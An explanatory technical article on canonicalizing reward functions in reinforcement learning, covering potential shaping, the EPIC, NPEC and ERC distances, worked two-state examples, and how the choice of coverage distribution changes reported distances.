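# Canonical forms of reward functions: removing shaping and scale to compare and interpret rewards

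## Equivalent reward functions and what a canonical form is

In reinforcement learning, a reward function expresses a task by assigning a number to every step an agent can take, and the agent learns to make its total as large as possible. Many different reward functions express the same task. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which behaviour is best. Neither does adding even large amounts to some rewards and subtracting them from others, as long as the changes cancel along every path the agent could follow. A canonicalization is a rule that picks one representative, the canonical form, from each family of equivalent reward functions. This lets people compare or interpret rewards without being distracted by differences that don't affect behaviour.

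The need to compare reward functions arises mainly when they are learned. Few real tasks have a reward function that a person could write down, so researchers fit one to demonstrations or to people's choices between alternatives, and then want to know how far it is from the reward they intended. They usually check by training an agent on the learned reward and watching what it does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) argues that this check is unreliable because training can fail with a correct reward or succeed with a wrong one. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent still goes to A, and the error shows only when A is out of reach and the agent goes to C instead of B. Comparing the reward functions directly avoids both problems, but it requires an exact definition of when two functions that look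 different are equivalent.

### The setting, and two rewards that look unrelated

The standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. R(s,a,s') is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s'. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of a path is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t (counting from 0) multiplied by γ^t so that later rewards count for less. The expected return J(π) of a policy π is the average return over the paths it may produce, and its value function V^π(s) is the same average for paths that start in s. Ranking all policies by J gives the policy order.

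The running example is a process with two states, x and y, and a discount factor of 0.5. The agent has two actions: "stay" always keeps it where it is, and "switch" always moves it to the other state. The start and end of a move determine the action, so four numbers describe a reward, one for each of the moves xx, xy, yx and yy, where xy is the move from x to y. The reward R1 is 1 on the moves that end in y (xy and yy) and 0 on the other two. The best policy under R1 is to go to y and stay there.

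Now take a second reward, R2, which gives 0 for staying in x, 3 for moving from x to y, −4 for moving back, and −1 for staying in y. R1 and R2 rank all policies identically, even though R2 seems to describe a different task, because its reward per step is higher for staying in x than for staying in y.

### Potential shaping

R2 comes from R1 by potential shaping. Choose any function Φ of the state, the potential, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward of every transition. With Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 4, the additions are

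- 0 on xx,
- 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 on xy,
- 0 − 4 = −4 on yx,
- 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2 on yy,

and R1 plus these is R2.

To see why this is harmless, add up the discounted additions along a path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The sum telescopes. The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it, the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on, which leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). Φ is bounded because there are finitely many states, and γ is below 1, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows. Shaping therefore changes the return of every infinite path from s₀ by exactly −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

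Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list what follows. Each policy's value function drops by Φ(s). Its expected return J drops by the average of Φ over the starting states, and since the starting state does not depend on the policy, this drop is the same for all policies. The advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is in a state than the policy's usual behaviour there, does not change at all. The example bears this out for the four policies that never randomize:

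| Action in x | Action in y | R1, from x | R1, from y | R2, from x | R2, from y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| switch | stay | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| switch | switch | 4/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | −10/3 |
| stay | stay | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| stay | switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

From x the two rewards give equal returns, because Φ(x) = 0. From y every return is lower by 4. The reward of −1 for each step spent in y offsets the extra reward for entering y. An agent that starts in x receives 3 for entering y and then loses a discounted total of 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 by staying there, so its return is 2, the same as under R1.

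Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with Φ equal to c/(γ − 1) in every state. At γ = 0.5, raising all rewards by 1 is the same as shaping with Φ = −2 everywhere.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies under every transition function. They also proved a converse, which Gleave and colleagues report as follows: any other additive change will, for some reward and some transition function, produce a set of optimal policies that shares no member with the original set. In the two-state process, a designer who wants to hurry the agent towards y might add a bonus of 3 to the move xy only. The policy that goes to y and stays there would then earn 5 from x, but the policy that switches for ever would earn 16/3, because it collects the bonus on every round trip. Shaping prevents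 the agent from gaining by looping in this way. Under R2, a round trip from x gains an extra 2 on the way to y and loses an extra 4 on the way back, which one step of discounting reduces to 2, so the two changes cancel.

The converse concerns changes that have to be safe in every environment. Someone who knows the environment has more room.

### Scaling, and rewards that differ only across next states

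Multiplying a reward by a constant c > 0 multiplies every return by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A negative constant would reverse the ranking. Like shaping, positive scaling preserves the ranking under any dynamics. Gleave and colleagues define two rewards as equivalent when shaping and positive scaling together turn one into the other.

A further harmless change, S'-redistribution, depends on the transition function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* as any change that preserves the expected reward of every state-action pair, averaged over next states. If switching from x in the example succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise left the agent in x, the action's expected reward under R1 would be 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A reward function that gives 0 for a successful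 switch and 4 for a failed one has the same expected reward, 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Expected returns depend on the reward only through such averages, so no policy's J changes, even though the second function rewards the agent for failing. The two functions are no longer equivalent if switching always succeeds, because the second then gives the agent nothing for moving to y.

S'-redistribution also permits any change to the rewards of transitions that cannot occur. In the original example, without the slip, these are the only changes it permits, because each action has only one possible outcome. R1 gives a reward of 1 for arriving in y, so it assigns 1 to the transition (x, stay, y). That transition never happens, so replacing the 1 with a million would not affect any policy.

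Much of the literature therefore writes rewards as functions of state and action alone, because averaging over next states preserves the order of policies. Skalse and Abate keep the next state in their 2024 paper because the averaged reward matches the original under only one transition function, and some of their results compare several transition functions.

### When two rewards share a policy order

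Shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution each preserve the policy order in a given environment. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that nothing else does. In a process with finitely many states and actions, all of whose states the agent can reach, two rewards have the same policy order if and only if some combination of these three changes turns one into the other. The shaping must use the discount factor of the process and the redistribution its transition function. The starting distribution turns out not to matter: rewards that agree on the order for one such distribution agree for all of them. (Having the same optimal policies is a weaker condition, and more pairs of rewards meet it.)

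It follows from the above that the three changes preserve the order of policies. The 2024 paper uses a dimension count to show the converse, that any order-preserving change is a combination of these three. Each policy has a visit count for each transition, which measures how often the policy makes that transition, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return J is the sum over transitions of the visit count times the reward, so J is linear in the visit counts.

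In the two-state process, a policy is two numbers, the probability of switching in x and the probability of switching in y, and the visit counts of all policies together fill a two-dimensional region. Expected return is a linear function on this region, so it has two slopes and a constant. The constant does not affect the ranking of policies, and two such functions give the same ranking only if their slopes agree up to a common positive factor. A reward has four numbers, one for each transition that can occur. Shaping accounts for two of these four dimensions, one for each value of Φ, and the remaining two determine the slopes. Positive scaling is therefore the only other change to the reward that preserves the ranking. With |S| states and |A| actions, the region has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, and shaping and redistribution account for all the other dimensions of the reward.

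A canonicalization might target either of two equivalence classes. The smaller one, shaping and scaling, contains rewards that rank policies the same way in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. The larger one adds S'-redistribution and contains all the rewards that rank policies the same way in one particular environment. Someone who expects the dynamics to change should want the smaller class, since the reward for failed switches belongs to the larger one and becomes wrong as soon as the slip disappears. For someone who is sure of the dynamics, the smaller class is too narrow, because it treats some rewards as different even though they rank policies the same way in that environment.

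### Why a plain distance fails

L2 distance, the obvious way to compare two rewards, can be smaller for rewards that rank policies in opposite orders than for rewards that rank them the same way. It treats each reward as a list of numbers and takes the square root of the sum of the squared differences. R1 and R2 rank policies the same way, but their differences over the four possible moves are 0, 2, −4 and −2, so the distance between them is √24, or about 4.9. The negative of R1 gives −1 for every arrival in y and ranks all policies in reverse, yet its distance from R1 is only √8, or about 2.8.

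Differences in scale alone can make L2 distance misleading. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that R and cR rank policies identically for any positive c, but the L2 distance between them grows without limit as c grows. They also note that εR and −εR rank policies in opposite order, but the distance between them goes to zero as ε does. Hong and colleagues (2023) used L2 distance to study how much a wrong model of human behaviour distorts the reward inferred from that behaviour, and Skalse and Abate criticize this choice for these reasons.

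A useful distance has to put R1 and R2 at zero from each other. A strict metric is zero only between identical objects, so we need a pseudometric, which can also be zero between different ones. It keeps the other rules of distance: it is never negative, every object is at zero from itself, the distance is the same in both directions, and going through a third object is never shorter than going direct. Gleave and colleagues point out a practical use for the last rule, the triangle inequality. If querying the true reward takes a lot of time or money, one can build a stand-in once that lies within ε of it. The distance from any learned reward to the true one is then at most its distance to the stand-in plus ε.

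### Canonicalize, normalize, compare

The distances in this literature share three steps. The first canonicalizes each reward, which removes shaping and, in some methods, S'-redistribution. The second normalizes each canonical form by dividing it by a measure of its size, which removes positive scaling. The third compares the two results with an ordinary distance.

Most of the difficulty lies in the first step. Loosely defined, a canonicalization maps all rewards in a class to the same reward. The STARC paper adds three requirements. The canonical form must belong to the same class as the original reward, so that the two differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution. Two rewards can have the same canonical form only if they are in the same class, which excludes a rule that maps every reward to zero. The canonicalization must also be linear.

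For the two-state process, we can build such a rule by hand by choosing Φ so that staying put earns nothing in either state, and ignoring the transitions that cannot occur. Shaping adds γΦ(x) − Φ(x) = −0.5Φ(x) to the move xx, so Φ(x) must be twice the reward on xx. Similarly, Φ(y) must be twice the reward on yy. For R1, Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 2, so the shaped reward is 0 on xx, 1 + 1 = 2 on xy, 0 − 2 = −2 on yx and 0 on yy. For R2, Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = −2, so the shaped rewards, in the same order, are 0, 3 − 1 = 2, −4 + 2 = −2 and 0. The two rewards have the same canonical form, which is easier to read than R2 because it shows directly that moving to y gains 2 compared with staying in x for good, and moving back loses 2 compared with staying in y.

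The L2 size of (0, 2, −2, 0) is √8, and dividing by it gives roughly (0, 0.71, −0.71, 0). R1, R2 and any positive multiple of either all end up at this same list, so the distance between them is zero. The negative of R1 ends up at (0, −0.71, 0.71, 0), at distance 2 from R1, the largest distance possible between two lists of size 1. A reward that gives 1 for every move makes all policies equally good, and its canonical form is zero everywhere. The STARC definition leaves this form as it is, because its size is zero and one cannot divide by zero.

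The hand-made rule works only because every state in the example has an action that leads straight back to it. Most processes have no such action, so determining the potential requires another method.

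## Subtracting average rewards (EPIC)

Gleave and colleagues obtain the potential from averages, which they can compute even for states that have no action leading back to them. Their distance, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), uses the average reward for leaving each state when the action and next state are random. Shaping shifts these averages in a predictable way, so subtracting them removes the shaping.

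### The formula

The user first chooses a distribution D_S over states and a distribution D_A over actions. Let S and S' be two independent draws from D_S, and A a draw from D_A. The canonical form of R is

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')],

where E is the average over the draws. Write m(s) for the average reward out of state s, E[R(s,A,S')], and M for the average of m over D_S. The formula becomes

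C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM.

The first term is the original reward. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the reward for every transition out of s, so m(s) also contains −Φ(s), and subtracting m(s) cancels it. Shaping also adds γΦ(s') to the reward for every transition into s', which is cancelled by the −γΦ(s') in γm(s'). The last term, −γM, is the same for all transitions and removes the constant that the other terms leave. If rewards do not depend on the action, the average over A is unnecessary. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025), which learns a reward from visual observations alone, uses EPIC in this form.

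The three added terms form a shaping term with potential m(s) + γM/(1 − γ), so C(R) is in the same shaping class as R. The potential EPIC uses is the value function of a policy that draws its actions from D_A, in an environment where every action sends the agent to a random state drawn from D_S. Starting from s, the policy's expected reward is m(s) in the first step and M in every later step, so its value at s is m(s) + γM + γ²M + …, which equals the potential.

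### Why shaping drops out

The proof is a substitution. Replace R by R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s), and write F for the average of Φ over D_S. The average reward out of s becomes m(s) + γF − Φ(s), because S' follows the same distribution whatever s is. The overall average becomes M + γF − F. The canonical form of R' is then

R(s,a,s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)
+ γ[m(s') + γF − Φ(s')]
− [m(s) + γF − Φ(s)]
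− γ[M + γF − F].

The γΦ(s') in the first line cancels with the second line, and the −Φ(s) cancels with the third. The terms in F sum to γ²F − γF − γ²F + γF = 0. This leaves R(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γM, the canonical form of R.

This works for any choice of D_S and D_A, as long as S and S' have the same distribution and S' does not depend on the state before it. If S' came from the environment's transition function, the average of Φ(S') would differ from state to state, and the terms in F would no longer cancel.

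### Which member of the class EPIC picks

For every state s, the average of C(R) over transitions out of s is zero when the action is drawn from D_A and the next state from D_S. In this average, R contributes m(s) and γm(s') contributes γM. The other two terms, −m(s) and −γM, do not depend on the action or next state, so the total is m(s) + γM − m(s) − γM = 0. Gleave and colleagues prove only that the average over all transitions is zero, which follows from this result.

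No other member of the shaping class averages zero out of every state. Suppose two members do, and let Φ be the potential that turns one into the other. The shaping term is the difference between them, so it also averages zero out of every state. If F is the average of Φ, this means γF − Φ(s) = 0 for all s. Φ therefore equals γF everywhere, so its average F also equals γF. Since γ is below 1, F must be 0, so Φ is zero and the two members are the same reward.

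Applying C a second time changes nothing, because the averages m(s) and M of a canonical form are already zero. Since C is also linear, it is a projection, though in general an oblique one.

In the two-state example, let D_S and D_A be uniform. R1 gives 1 for every arrival in y, so m(x), m(y) and M are all 0.5. The added terms come to 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = −0.5 on every move, which turns R1 from (0, 1, 0, 1) into (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), in the order xx, xy, yx, yy. For the shaped version R2, the averages are m(x) = 1.5, m(y) = −2.5 and M = −0.5:

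| Move | R2 | γm(s') | −m(s) | −γM | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xx | 0 | 0.75 | −1.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| xy | 3 | −1.25 | −1.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| yx | −4 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| yy | −1 | −1.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The canonical forms agree, and they differ from the form built by hand earlier, (0, 2, −2, 0), only by shaping with Φ(x) = 1 and Φ(y) = −1. The hand-made rule picks the equivalent reward in which staying put earns nothing, while EPIC picks the one in which a random transition from any state earns nothing on average. Both conventions are legitimate. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares choosing a representative to gauge fixing in physics, where physicists fix by convention a quantity that has no physical effect.

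### From canonical forms to a distance

EPIC compares two canonical forms by their correlation. The Pearson correlation ρ(X,Y) of two random quantities is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 if one quantity is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, and −1 if the multiple is negative. The Pearson distance is

D_ρ(X,Y) = √((1 − ρ(X,Y))/2),

which runs from 0 at perfect correlation to 1 at perfect anticorrelation, and is about 0.71 when the two quantities are uncorrelated. To get the EPIC distance between two rewards, one draws transitions from the coverage distribution D and takes the Pearson distance between the values of the two canonical forms on them. Positive scaling has no effect on a correlation, so no separate normalization is necessary. R1 and R2 are at distance 0, and R1 and its negative are at distance 1.

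EPIC nevertheless fits the three-step scheme. Skalse and colleagues write it as half the L2 distance between the canonical forms after dividing each by its L2 norm, with every transition weighted by its probability under D. Gleave and colleagues prove the same equality. It requires the canonical forms to average zero over D, which they do if D draws the state, action and next state independently from D_S, D_A and D_S. For other choices of D, the average may not be zero, and the correlation in EPIC subtracts it.

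Outside small finite problems, one must estimate the averages from samples. Gleave and colleagues draw one batch of transitions from D and a second batch of state-action pairs from D_S and D_A. For each transition in the first batch, they compute the average rewards out of s and s' over the whole second batch, so the number of reward evaluations grows with the product of the batch sizes. They leave out the constant γM because adding a constant doesn't change the correlation.

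### Transitions that cannot happen

Because EPIC draws S and S' independently, it evaluates rewards on transitions that cannot happen in the environment. In the two-state example, the average for x includes (x, stay, y), even though "stay" never leads from x to y. This caused no problem above because R1 and R2 depend only on where a move starts and ends.

Changing R1 on that one transition from 1 to 9 doesn't change any policy's return. But m(x) rises from 0.5 to 2.5 and M from 0.5 to 1.5, and the canonical form on the four possible moves becomes (−2, −2, 0, 0). If D is uniform over these moves, the new form is uncorrelated with (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5), so the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.71, even though they rank all policies identically in this environment.

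Whether this is a fault depends on how much one trusts the dynamics to stay the same. Suppose that "stay" in x began to take the agent to y one time in five. Under R1, the agent should still switch to y at once, for a return of 2. Under the altered reward, it does better to keep choosing "stay" until it reaches y, for a return of about 3.3. EPIC detects this difference before the dynamics change. This is intentional. Gleave and colleagues made their canonical form depend only on the states, the actions and γ (given D_S and D_A) because a transition that is impossible in training may become possible in deployment.

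A deterministic three-by-three gridworld with several hand-written rewards illustrates the benefit of comparing rewards directly. The EPIC distance between a sparse reward, Sparse, and its shaped, dense version is 0. Two other rewards, Path and Cliff, have identical optimal policies when every move succeeds, but their distance is 0.27, not far below the 0.37 between Sparse and Cliff. Path and Cliff induce very different optimal policies once moves become random, which watching agents trained in the deterministic grid would not reveal.

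EPIC needs meaningful rewards even for impossible transitions. A hand-written formula can supply them, but a learned reward function has not been trained on any. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room, for which the learned value is likely to be arbitrarily wrong. EPIC averages such values into every canonical reward. Jenner and colleagues similarly object that the distances can come out unreasonably high, and propose a canonicalization restricted to transitions that have not been ruled out. The proof of invariance also assumes that all the required transitions are available, which may not hold for estimates from limited data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) confirms that EPIC removes all shaping when they are available, but can leave some when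 samples are missing.

### Two alternatives that avoid canonical forms

Gleave and colleagues knew of no earlier method for measuring the distance between rewards without training a policy, so they built two to compare with EPIC.

Nearest point in equivalence class (NPEC) starts with the smallest distance from R_B to any reward equivalent to R_A. This distance doubles when R_B doubles, so NPEC divides it by the distance from R_B to the nearest pure shaping term. The result lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't change when either reward is shaped or multiplied by a positive constant. Minimizing over both equivalence classes instead would always give 0, because both rewards could be scaled towards zero.

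However, NPEC is not symmetric, so it is not a pseudometric. The paper's counterexample has two states and one action, compares rewards only on moves from a state to itself, and sets γ to 1, so shaping adds nothing to these moves. R_A is 0 in the first state and 2 in the second, and R_B is 1 in both. Halving R_A gives (0, 1), which differs from R_B by 0.5 on average, but every positive multiple of R_B differs from R_A by at least 1 on average. Both rewards have an average size of 1, so NPEC is 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other.

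In practice, the search is the larger problem. Outside small finite cases, NPEC requires training a neural network to represent the potential, and the training may not reach the minimum. The numerator and denominator are then both too large, so their ratio can be too high or too low.

Episode return correlation (ERC) is the Pearson distance between the returns that two rewards give to the same set of episodes. It is easy to compute, and researchers had already drawn scatterplots of such returns. But shaping changes the return of an infinite episode by −Φ(s₀), which is the same for all episodes only if they all start in the same state.

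The table of returns in the first section shows the effect. Starting each of the four deterministic policies once in x and once in y gives eight episodes. Among the four episodes from either state alone, the returns under R1 and R2 are perfectly correlated. Over all eight, the correlation is only about 0.25, so the ERC distance between these two equivalent rewards is 0.61. A larger difference in potential between the starting states makes this worse, until the returns depend almost entirely on where an episode started. Shaping two unrelated rewards with the same potential of this kind drives ERC to 0, and shaping them with opposite potentials drives it to 1.

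### Results on PointMass

Both failures appear in PointMass, a simulated task in which an agent accelerates left or right along a line to reach a goal. The sparse reward is 1 near the goal, and the dense reward adds a shaping term based on distance to the goal. Gleave and colleagues treat the two rewards as equivalent, so the correct distance between them is 0. EPIC's estimate was below 0.001. NPEC gave 0.58 because its search stopped before finding the minimum, and ERC gave 0.56 because PointMass episodes start from random states.

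The authors also recorded what it cost to make 25 comparisons among five reward functions on this task, along with the width of the widest 95% confidence interval:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Reward evaluations | Widest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC, batches of 4,096 | 17 | 17 million | 0.023 |
| EPIC, batches of 32,768 | 6,738 | 1.07 billion | 0.006 |
| NPEC | 29,769 | 75 million | 0.316 |
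| ERC | 1,376 | 6.6 million | 0.016 |
| Training policies instead | 14,745 | 75 million | not given |

The paper reports inconsistent running times for NPEC, 31 hours in the main text and 29,769 seconds (a little over 8 hours) in the appendix. Either way, NPEC took longer than training policies, which the direct comparison was supposed to make unnecessary. The coarse EPIC run took 17 seconds and gave much tighter estimates.

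NPEC does better where it can be computed exactly. In the gridworld, it gives results similar to EPIC's but separates the rewards less well. Its distances from the Penalty reward to the others all lie between 0.98 and 1, while EPIC's range from 0.66 to 1. On two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, NPEC again had to be approximated, and the estimates often exceeded its theoretical maximum of 1.

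ERC gave reasonable results on the two robots, where all the rewards have similar shaping, and on Hopper it reflected a similarity that EPIC missed. Some of the Hopper rewards are for running and others for backflips, each either forward or backward. The EPIC distance between every running reward and every backflip reward is about 0.71, the value for uncorrelated rewards. The ERC distance is smaller when the direction is the same. Gleave and colleagues conclude that ERC can be attractive in some circumstances, but they warn against relying on it alone because shaping can make its distances misleading.

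## How the chosen distributions change the result

EPIC removes shaping for any choice of D_S and D_A, so equivalent rewards are always at distance 0. The distance between rewards that are not equivalent can change a great deal with the choice of distributions.

D_S and D_A set the averages, which determine which member of the shaping class becomes the canonical form. The coverage distribution D sets how much each transition counts in the correlation. Gleave and colleagues note that a state's reward has no effect on the distance if neither D_S nor D ever produces that state. Skalse and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining EPIC so that D_S and D_A must give every state and every action a positive probability.

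### How far one wrong value spreads

Proposition 4.3 of the EPIC paper measures how much the averages depend on any single reward value. Suppose the reward for going from state u to state v by action b is too high by λ. The average reward out of u, m(u), then rises by

δ = λ · D_A(b) · D_S(v),

which is the error times the probability of drawing that action and that next state. The overall average M rises by D_S(u) · δ, and the averages for all other states stay the same. The terms that the canonicalization adds, γm(s') − m(s) − γM, therefore change by

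- −δ(1 + γD_S(u)) on moves from u to another state,
- −δ(1 − γ + γD_S(u)) on moves from u to itself,
- γδ(1 − D_S(u)) on moves into u from another state,
- −γδD_S(u) on all other moves.

The canonical form changes most on moves from u to another state, and the size of that change, λ(1 + γD_S(u)) · D_A(b) · D_S(v), is the quantity in the proposition. In the previous section's two-state example, the reward for one impossible transition, (x, stay, y), rose from 1 to 9. With uniform distributions, δ is 8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2, and this one wrong value changes the canonical form on all four possible moves, by −1.5 on xx, −2.5 on xy, 0.5 on yx and −0.5 on yy.

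Gleave and colleagues conclude that D_S and D_A should be broad. With 100 states, 10 actions and uniform distributions, an error of 1 in one reward value changes the added terms by about 0.001. If D_S put 0.9 of its probability on v and D_A always chose b, the same error would change them by at least 0.9.

Broad distributions protect against isolated errors, but not against errors that many values share. If each action in the 100-state process leads to one next state, only one in a hundred of the values averaged in m(u) belongs to a transition that can happen. With a uniform D_S, the average depends almost entirely on the other 99 in each hundred, where a learned reward is unreliable. Wulfe and colleagues therefore draw next states from the dynamics instead.

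### One pair of rewards, many distances

The two-state example shows how much the choice of distributions can change the result for two fixed rewards. None of the papers works through this example, and all the figures below come from applying the EPIC formula by hand.

Let R3 be the reward that gives 1 for the move from x to y and 0 for the other three moves. Like R1, which gives 1 for every move that ends in y, it makes leaving x worthwhile. Once in y, the agent should stay there under R1, but under R3 it should go back to x so that it can make the rewarded move again.

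Let p be the probability that D_S gives to y, and let D draw the start and end of each move independently from D_S. For R3, the average reward is p out of x and 0 out of y, so M = p(1 − p). The canonical forms are as follows:

| Move | Weight in D (p = 0.5) | R1 | R3 | Weight in D (p = 0.9) | R1 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xx | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.375 | 0.01 | −0.9 | −0.495 |
| xy | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.055 |
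| yx | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.125 | 0.09 | −0.9 | 0.405 |
| yy | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.125 | 0.81 | 0.1 | −0.045 |

On moves out of x, the canonical form of R3 is that of R1 multiplied by 1 − γp, which is positive and so preserves the sign. On moves out of y, the factor is −γp, which reverses the sign. The distance between the two rewards therefore depends on how much weight each state gets. With p = 0.5, the correlation is 0.45 and the EPIC distance is 0.53. With p = 0.9, nine in ten of the sampled moves start in y, the correlation falls to −0.76, and the distance rises to 0.94. With a weight of 0.9 on x instead, the distance is 0.17.

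The distance approaches 0 as p approaches 0 and approaches 1 as p approaches 1, so a user could get any result in between from the same two rewards by choosing p. None of these results is a mistake, because it makes little difference which of the two rewards an agent has if it is nearly always in x, while the rewards are close to opposites for an agent that is nearly always in y.

Changing the averaging and the comparison separately shows that both contribute:

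| | D from p = 0.5 | D from p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Averages from p = 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Averages from p = 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The distribution used for the comparison has the larger effect here. The distribution p used for averaging also matters, because changing it adds a shaping term to the canonical form of R3. This term varies from move to move, and the correlation is unaffected by an added term only if that term is the same for every move.

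### The PointMaze study

Rewards learned by real algorithms may be less sensitive to the chosen distributions than this pair. Gleave and colleagues tested four algorithms in PointMaze, a simulated task in which an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. Regress fitted a model directly to labels from the true reward, and Pref fitted one to comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert demonstrations. AIRL SO learned a reward that depended only on the state, while AIRL SA learned one that depended on the state and action.

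The authors took D from three policies in turn: one that acts at random, an expert, and a mixture that switches between the two with probability 0.05 at each step. They set D_S and D_A to the frequencies of states and actions in D, so all three distributions changed together. The table gives the EPIC distances from the true reward, multiplied by 1,000, and the true return of policies trained on each reward. Policies trained on the true reward itself averaged −5.19.

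| Reward | Random | Expert | Mixture | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regress | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Pref | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| AIRL SO | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 |
| AIRL SA | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, no EPIC distance changes by as much as a factor of two, and the ranking is the same in every column. The two alternatives from the previous section vary more. Under NPEC, AIRL SO is 96 times as far from the true reward as Pref with random coverage, but only twice as far with expert coverage. The same ratio falls from 22 to about 1.5 for ERC, and only from about 8 to 5 for EPIC. EPIC's ranking is stable partly because of which rewards were compared. The two good ones are several times closer to the true reward than the two bad ones, so a moderate change in the distances cannot put a bad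 one ahead of a good one.

Gleave and colleagues designed the reward in the last row, Mirage, to make the method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one "mirage" state, where the reward is higher than at the goal. The random policy seldom reaches this state because it is far from the start, on the other side of the wall. The expert is even less likely to reach it because it is not on the way to the goal. Under both distributions, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards, yet policies trained on it do about as badly as those trained on AIRL SA. Only the distance under the mixture, 397, shows the problem.

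The mixture works because it switches policies during an episode. The expert's actions take the agent around the wall, and random actions then take it off the path to the goal. Pooling separate random and expert episodes would probably not have helped, since neither kind reaches the mirage often.

Confidence intervals don't show the problem either. Under random coverage, the 95% interval for Mirage is 3.5 to 35.2, very wide for a mean of 17.0, but even its upper end is just below the interval for Regress. Under expert coverage, Mirage's interval is 0.02 to 0.09. These intervals measure only the uncertainty from sampling D, so they don't account for states that D almost never produces.

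Neural networks can learn spuriously high rewards in places that their training data barely covers. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found this when they trained reward models in a two-room grid, using data from agents that mostly stayed in one room. When they trained new agents from scratch on the reward from a single network, some ended up with a true return near zero, although the agents that supplied the data had behaved well. Averaging five networks removed these failures. A coverage distribution taken from the original agents would have the same gap as the training data, so it would probably miss the errors.

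### Deliberately bad distributions

An appendix to the EPIC paper repeats the PointMaze comparison with four coverage distributions that nobody would choose in practice. "Shuffled" (σ in the paper) draws states, actions and next states independently from their frequencies under the random policy. "Independent" draws every component of the state and next state from a normal distribution, and the actions uniformly. "Jail" confines the random policy to a tiny square that excludes the goal, and "wrong corner" follows a policy that goes to the corner opposite the goal. The EPIC distances, again multiplied by 1,000, are

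| Reward | Shuffled | Independent | Jail | Wrong corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regress | 128 | 398 | 705 | 206 |
| Pref | 147 | 433 | 463 | 349 |
| AIRL SO | 573 | 541 | 713 | 710 |
| AIRL SA | 771 | 628 | 558 | 669 |
| Mirage | 42.4 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The table shows that EPIC's ranking changes under two of these distributions, although the paper's main text reports only one. In the jail, Regress drops from first to third among the learned rewards, behind Pref and AIRL SA, and in the wrong corner the two AIRL rewards swap ranks. NPEC's ranking also changes under two, so EPIC has no advantage over NPEC in ranking on this test. ERC needs complete episodes, so it could be computed only for the last two distributions, and its ranking changes under both.

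The distances are much less stable than in the main study. Regress is 20 times as far from the true reward in the jail as under the ordinary random policy, and Mirage looks like the best reward in all four columns. Breadth alone is not enough to expose Mirage, since the independent distribution is very broad and still fails to do so. Gleave and colleagues point out that this distribution wastes probability on impossible transitions such as teleporting.

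### When averaging and comparison do not match

Gleave and colleagues allow D to differ from the distributions used to compute the averages. Skalse and colleagues warn in a footnote that this breaks some of EPIC's theoretical results. They examine the L2 formula for EPIC, which requires D to match those distributions, and find the EPIC paper somewhat ambiguous about this condition. In the two-state example, with averages from p = 0.5 and D from p = 0.9, the canonical form of R1 averages 0.4 over D instead of 0. The L2 formula then gives a distance of 0.85 between R1 and R3, while the correlation gives 0.80. Equivalent rewards remain at distance 0 and the triangle inequality still holds, because these properties depend only on the correlation and the invariance of the canonical form.

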